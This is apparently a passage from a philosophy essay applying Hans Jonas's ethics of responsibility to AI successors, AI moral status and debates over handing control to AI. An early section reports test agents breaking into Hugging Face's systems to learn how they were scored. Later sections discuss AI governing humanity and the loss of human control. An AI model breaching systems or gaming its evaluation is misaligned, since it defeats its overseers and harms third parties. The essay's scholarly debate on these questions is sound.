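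Jonas was right about the torpedo, but it is less clear that purposes can come only from metabolism. A tardigrade, a tiny animal, can dry out, stop nearly all its chemistry for years and revive in water, so it can exist at rest, as a machine does. People also have purposes that have nothing to do with staying alive, such as finishing a proof. Human purposes may have begun with animals' need for food, but this doesn't show that purposes can't begin in another way.

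### Do AI agents have purposes?

AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal, are a harder case than torpedoes. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI had not wanted them to do this, so we cannot say that they were simply serving their maker's purpose, as a torpedo does.

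It doesn't follow that the agents had purposes in Jonas's sense. A faulty thermostat may heat a house to 40 degrees without anyone, including the thermostat, wanting it to. The agents were far more flexible than a thermostat, but Jonas would ask whether anything was at stake for them. OpenAI could have shut them down and started them again from stored copies.

Engineers could make an agent more like an organism, for example by requiring it to earn money for its computing costs or stop running. Jonas could object that it would only be acting out a need its makers had given it. But a fox's hunger is its own even though it came from natural selection. To keep the distinction, Jonas would have to say that only the fox feels its need. His case would then depend on whether machines can feel, not on whether they have a metabolism.

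Researchers disagree about whether AI systems could be conscious. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that some AI systems may realistically become conscious or "robustly agentic" in the near future, and that their interests might then matter morally. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, which is close to Jonas's view. An AI system's statements about its feelings are poor evidence, because it has learned from an enormous number of human descriptions of feelings and could produce similar ones without having any feelings.

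Moral status would not be enough to make a machine a suitable successor, because a being can have moral status without being able to bear responsibility. A newborn, for example, can suffer, so people can wrong it, but it cannot bear responsibility. If the only conscious beings left were contented machines that could never answer for what they did, the last generation would have broken Jonas's duty, just as it would have by leaving only non-human animals.

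Jonas thought that responsibility requires both the reason to recognise a claim and the feeling that moves someone to act on it. A company seems to have duties, such as owing its customers a refund, though it has no feelings of its own. But it acts through people, who can see that a customer has a fair complaint and be ashamed of having ignored it. Present AI systems can explain what a promise requires and often do it, but nobody knows whether anything in them corresponds to the feeling that moves a person to act.

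Jonas also thought that a responsible being must be able to go wrong. He warned that the perfect citizen of utopia would be a "flattened, behaviorally conditioned homunculus", an artificial little man. An AI system that its developers had made incapable of questioning an instruction would have the same defect. Training alone doesn't prevent a machine from being responsible, since a woman raised to be reliably honest is still responsible for what she does. But the machine would have to be able to examine its training and reject some of it. Such a machine might be a better successor, but its developers would find it harder to control.

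### The case for artificial successors

A few people would welcome the end of humanity if something better followed. Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis calls human beings "an intermediary step" and compares them to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Elon Musk has used the same comparison, and said that a superintelligence reaching the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

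This comparison is a weak argument. Even if a woman's life is a step towards her granddaughter's, that was not its purpose.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, has given a fuller one. In a 2023 talk he urged people to prepare for succession instead of resisting it, and in a 2025 interview he set out his reasoning in four steps:

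1. No government or other body speaks for humanity as a whole and can decide how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that AI systems or people greatly enhanced by technology will inevitably succeed present-day humanity. He thinks people can choose to see these successors as offspring and be proud of them.

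His first step describes a political difficulty rather than a law of nature. Governments have sometimes overcome such difficulties, as when they phased out the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, drew this distinction in a lecture, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said that people in the industry expect AI to take over from humans because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good.

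The comparison with offspring also fails because parents who have a child decide for their own family, and the child does not stop their neighbours from having children. A few companies that built humanity's successors would be deciding for every family on Earth.

Dan Faggella, an entrepreneur who writes about AI, defines a *worthy successor* as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and able to keep discovering new things to do and to value. Evolution gives his view some support. If fish had been able to stop land animals from evolving, and had done so, there would have been no music or mathematics, and people may be in a similar position now.

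We don't ask what fish *ought* to have done, because fish, unlike people, cannot have duties. People may have duties to themselves and one another that do not depend on who would make the best use of the universe.

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns discusses several philosophers who would accept artificial successors. One of them, Derek Shiller, argues that if the resources needed for a human life with a wellbeing score of 60 could instead support a machine with a score of 100, people should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and use the resources for the machines. People could do this without killing anyone, by having no children. But his argument assumes that the happiness a possible being would have is a reason to create it, which Frick and Narveson deny. It would also imply that ordinary people should be replaced with unusually cheerful ones.

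Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have a better argument that does not depend on maximizing happiness. Bostrom sees no reason to think that "the biological species concept tracks what we have reason to value". Ord points out that no other known beings are "responsive to moral reasons", and he would count any new kinds of moral agents as part of humanity. This is close to the responsibility reading of Jonas. If people are worth preserving because of what they can do, it looks like prejudice to exclude other beings that can do the same.

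One good reply is that, even if responsible machines are possible, people might be mistaken about a particular machine. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that their machines can bear responsibility. If the machines replace people, there is a 10 per cent chance that responsibility disappears from the Earth for good. People avoid that risk if they go on having children alongside the machines. Jonas's rule against staking humanity's existence would therefore forbid the replacement even on the responsibility reading, unless there were no realistic doubt about the machines.

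The other reply comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued that people have reason to keep a particular valuable thing even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. A museum that values a painting will not destroy it to make room for a slightly finer one. Similarly, someone who values humanity need not accept replacing it with machines that do the same things better. This reply does not assume that human bodies have special worth. But Cohen allowed that a large enough improvement could justify the exchange, so his argument supports a strong reason to keep humanity rather than Jonas's absolute duty.

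### What "humanity" consists of

Finneron-Burns thinks philosophers often argue about humanity's survival without agreeing on what humanity is. She tests the obvious definition, all living members of *Homo sapiens*, against cases in which the species survives but many people would say humanity is over. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but never rebuild the population. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In a third, every human life is wretched.

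These cases suggest that humanity consists partly of what people can do and how well they live. But if that were all, humanity could continue without any people, for example if everyone's mind were copied into a computer. Finneron-Burns therefore defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her view, "it is no better for intelligent life to continue with no humans" than for humanity to die out.

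| | Finneron-Burns | Jonas, human reading | Jonas, responsibility reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A couple survives but cannot rebuild the population** | Humanity has ended | It continues until they die | It continues until they die |
| **A virus permanently destroys everyone's reason** | Humanity has ended | The species continues, but without its essence | What the duty protects has gone |
| **Everyone is wretched but can still take responsibility** | Humanity has ended | It continues and must go on | It continues and must go on |
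| **Responsible machines replace people** | Humanity has ended | Humanity has ended | The machines satisfy the duty |

Jonas's treatment of the wretched is the more convincing account of what humanity is. People in a famine are not flourishing, but they are still part of humanity, and calling them human is one way of saying that others must help them. Finneron-Burns could reply that she means permanent and universal misery, but even then it would be clearer to say that humanity had survived in a terrible condition.

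A definition also cannot show that human bodies matter. Finneron-Burns recognises this and borrows an answer from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Whether humans or robots write symphonies may make no difference from the point of view of the universe, but it matters *to us* because we feel kinship with our own kind. This reasonably explains why people need not be neutral between themselves and machines, but it gives Jonas much less than he wanted. If human bodies matter because people care about them, they would no longer matter to a last generation that had stopped caring and was happy to leave the world to its machines.

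Finneron-Burns also questions how Frick describes humanity's value. He says people can cherish something without wanting more instances of it. She replies that this makes sense only about individual humans, since there can be only one humanity. But if the value of individual humans gives no reason to create more of them, she argues, people could respect that value and still let humanity die out. She prefers to compare humanity to a forest, whose keepers must plant new trees as the old ones die.

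Frick can accept the comparison, since he values the forest and not each possible tree. It also gives him a reason to deny that artificial successors could take humanity's place. If the keepers of an oak wood replaced every dying oak with a faster-growing pine, there would still be a forest, but they would have failed to preserve the wood in their care. However, Frick's list of what makes humanity special suggests that artificial successors could take its place, because it includes language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art and a sense of history, and a machine might one day have all of these.

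Frick ends his paper with a case in which human beings continue to exist, but each generation knows nothing of the one before and has to start from scratch. He thinks that "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost", although the species survives. Machines that had read Sophocles, remembered the last human beings and carried on their research would continue humanity better than these people if humanity is mainly a shared history. The people would continue it better if humanity is mainly a living species. Jonas's duty doesn't require anyone to remember the past, so the forgetful generations would satisfy it on both readings, provided they could still take responsibility for one another.

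### People survive but machines decide

AI could also take over without replacing anyone. Suppose ten billion people live in comfort in 2150 under a single AI system that runs the hospitals, courts, power stations and armies, and decides what scientists may study. It treats everyone kindly, and people still fall in love, bring up children and play chess, but nobody can overrule the system or switch it off.

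The duty of existence is satisfied, but the duty of essence, which requires that people remain capable of freedom and responsibility, is harder to apply. These people can still question an instruction, unlike those who have lost that ability through a genetic change. A father still has to answer for how he treats his daughter, and a friend can still break a promise.

But Jonas thought that people are responsible only for what is in their power. Once the system controls whether humanity survives, people can no longer be responsible for its survival. If the system cannot bear responsibility either, humanity's future depends on something that has no duty to protect it. People would still have responsibilities at home, but nobody would have the responsibility that mattered most to Jonas, which was to ensure that humanity continues to exist.

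A medieval peasant had no say in humanity's future and was still fully human, so having little power does not by itself breach the duty of essence. But peasants could rebel, and the king they rebelled against could bear responsibility. The people of 2150 have given up responsibility for their common future on behalf of all later generations, who can never take it back. They may also lose the ability to exercise it. Jonas feared "increasing social manageability at the price of individual autonomy", and people who have never made an important public decision may not know how to make one.

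Ngono and Tambanga argue in *Réflexion sur la responsabilité de l'IA* that responsibility in Jonas's sense can never pass to AI. They distinguish it from legal liability, which concerns blame for something that has already happened. Jonas's responsibility concerns the future, and requires those who have power to limit that power for the sake of whatever is vulnerable to it. A law could make a robot's insurance fund pay for an accident, but that would not mean the fund had taken care to prevent it.

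Ngono and Tambanga also draw on a myth that Jonas told in *The Concept of God after Auschwitz*. In the myth, God gave up all power so that the world could exist, and human beings became responsible for the world because God could no longer protect it. Ngono and Tambanga ask whether AI might become responsible in the same way if human beings gave up their power. They answer that it could not, and that the success of AI increases human responsibility.

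The myth will not persuade anyone who doesn't already find it illuminating, and Jonas did not want his ethics to depend on religion. His principle that responsibility grows with power applies only to beings that can recognise a duty, so a flood has no duty to spare a village. The principle would seem to count against their conclusion only if a very powerful AI could recognise a duty, since it would then have great responsibility. Their conclusion therefore holds for machines that cannot bear responsibility, but "never" is too strong unless they can show that no machine will ever be able to bear it.

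Wojewoda (2025), in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, is more cautious. He assumes that present machines are not conscious and says we therefore do not expect them to act responsibly, though he allows that conscious machines may come. Until then, the designers, trainers, owners and users remain responsible. He worries mainly that these people will stop feeling responsible, because machines increase people's power over the world but also separate them from the results, especially when a machine chooses both the specific goal and the means.

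His example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. He relies on an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported that the army accepted the system although it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each target. The army disputed this account and said that its systems were merely tools for analysts. If Abraham's report is accurate, people formally made each decision but hardly exercised any judgment, so keeping a person formally in charge is not enough to keep that person responsible.

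### The dispute over handing control to AI

In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies argued in public about how much control people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees at Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it to driving. They say that once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and that refusing to give up control may even be unethical.

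Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

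Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He has also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Amodei responded the day the report appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and wrote that people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for the sake of efficiency or security. As Castro explains, he thought the report had confused letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it complete a task from beginning to end. For tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, he said that giving AI more freedom to act is "clearly desirable in many cases", as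 quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). He also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they talk about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for AI companies to replace people with machines, so a company that does this cannot claim to respect democracy. That criticism applies equally to Amodei's rivals.

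Amodei, Altman and Wang now say nearly the same thing about the principle. The writer Scott Alexander is more willing to defend a handover to AI. As Teslo reads him, if people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI shared their values, he would prefer to tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". This is appealing because a wise and kind ruler might prevent wars and famines that human governments would cause. Teslo replies that it is unclear how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the arrangement.

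Jonas would have had mixed feelings about Alexander's proposal. He had written of a well-intentioned and well-informed tyranny, and an AI ruler might fit that description better than any human being. But his duty of essence counts against the proposal even if the AI is perfectly benevolent, because he put people's capacity for responsibility before their happiness. He also held that no one may risk humanity's essence for the sake of an improvement. Even a unanimous vote would not justify a permanent handover, because the voters would be giving up a responsibility that later generations ought to have and that they have no authority to waive.

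Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that companies can avoid a handover by rejecting it in principle. He thinks the other proposed plans are worse or would soon collapse, and that the only real alternative is not to build superintelligent AI. If he is right, a company that promises both superintelligence and lasting human control is promising something it doesn't know how to deliver. Jonas's test would then apply to the decision to build the system, because once it was running, people might no longer be able to choose which decisions to hand over.

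### Which decisions may people hand over?

Jonas's duty of essence suggests a rule for delegating decisions to AI, though he did not write one himself. Under it, people may hand over a task if they can still judge how well the machine does it, take the task back, and answer for having handed it over. The rule allows a great deal of delegation, because the duty protects people's capacity for responsibility and does not require them to do everything themselves.

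| Decision | Can people judge it and take it back? | Does the duty of essence allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Driving a car** | Yes, by comparing accident rates and keeping human drivers or other transport available | Yes |
| **Designing a cancer drug** | Yes, if doctors test it on patients before general use | Yes |
| **Writing software from beginning to end** | Only if people can check what it does and replace it | Yes, on that condition |
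| **Distributing a country's income** | Yes, if voters set the aims and can change the system | Yes, but not permanently |
| **Choosing whom to kill in war** | The army can withdraw the system but cannot undo the deaths | Perhaps, but the victims' rights may forbid it |
| **Building the next generation of AI without supervision** | Possibly not, if the new systems become too capable to control | No, if a permanent loss of control is a realistic possibility |
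| **Governing humanity for good** | No | No |

The comparison with self-driving cars therefore supports less than its defenders suggest. Nearly everyone agrees that a car should get people where they want to go without hurting anyone, and we can use accident records to judge how well it does this. People disagree about what a government should do, and a machine that predicted the effects of a tax better than any minister could still have no way to prove that one group ought to pay more so that another can pay less. It could give voters the predictions and leave that choice to them.

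Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but it doesn't settle every case, because an AI given enough tasks can end up governing. A country might let AI set interest rates, then hospital budgets, then prison sentences, each time because the machine did better than the officials. No single step would give AI control of the country, but after thirty years its parliament might be approving decisions that none of its members understood. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that before long "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". Voters would still have the legal power to take each task back, but they would not understand enough to use it responsibly.

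To prevent this, a parliament could make each delegation expire after, say, ten years unless renewed by a vote. It would also have to keep enough judges, doctors and engineers in practice to take over if it voted against renewal. This would cost money, and patients would sometimes die because doctors made mistakes that a machine would not. Jonas's duty gives a reason to accept some of this expense and harm, but patients have a claim not to receive worse treatment merely so that doctors can stay in practice. A hospital could meet much of that claim by letting doctors make their own diagnosis first and then compare it with the machine's before treatment begins.
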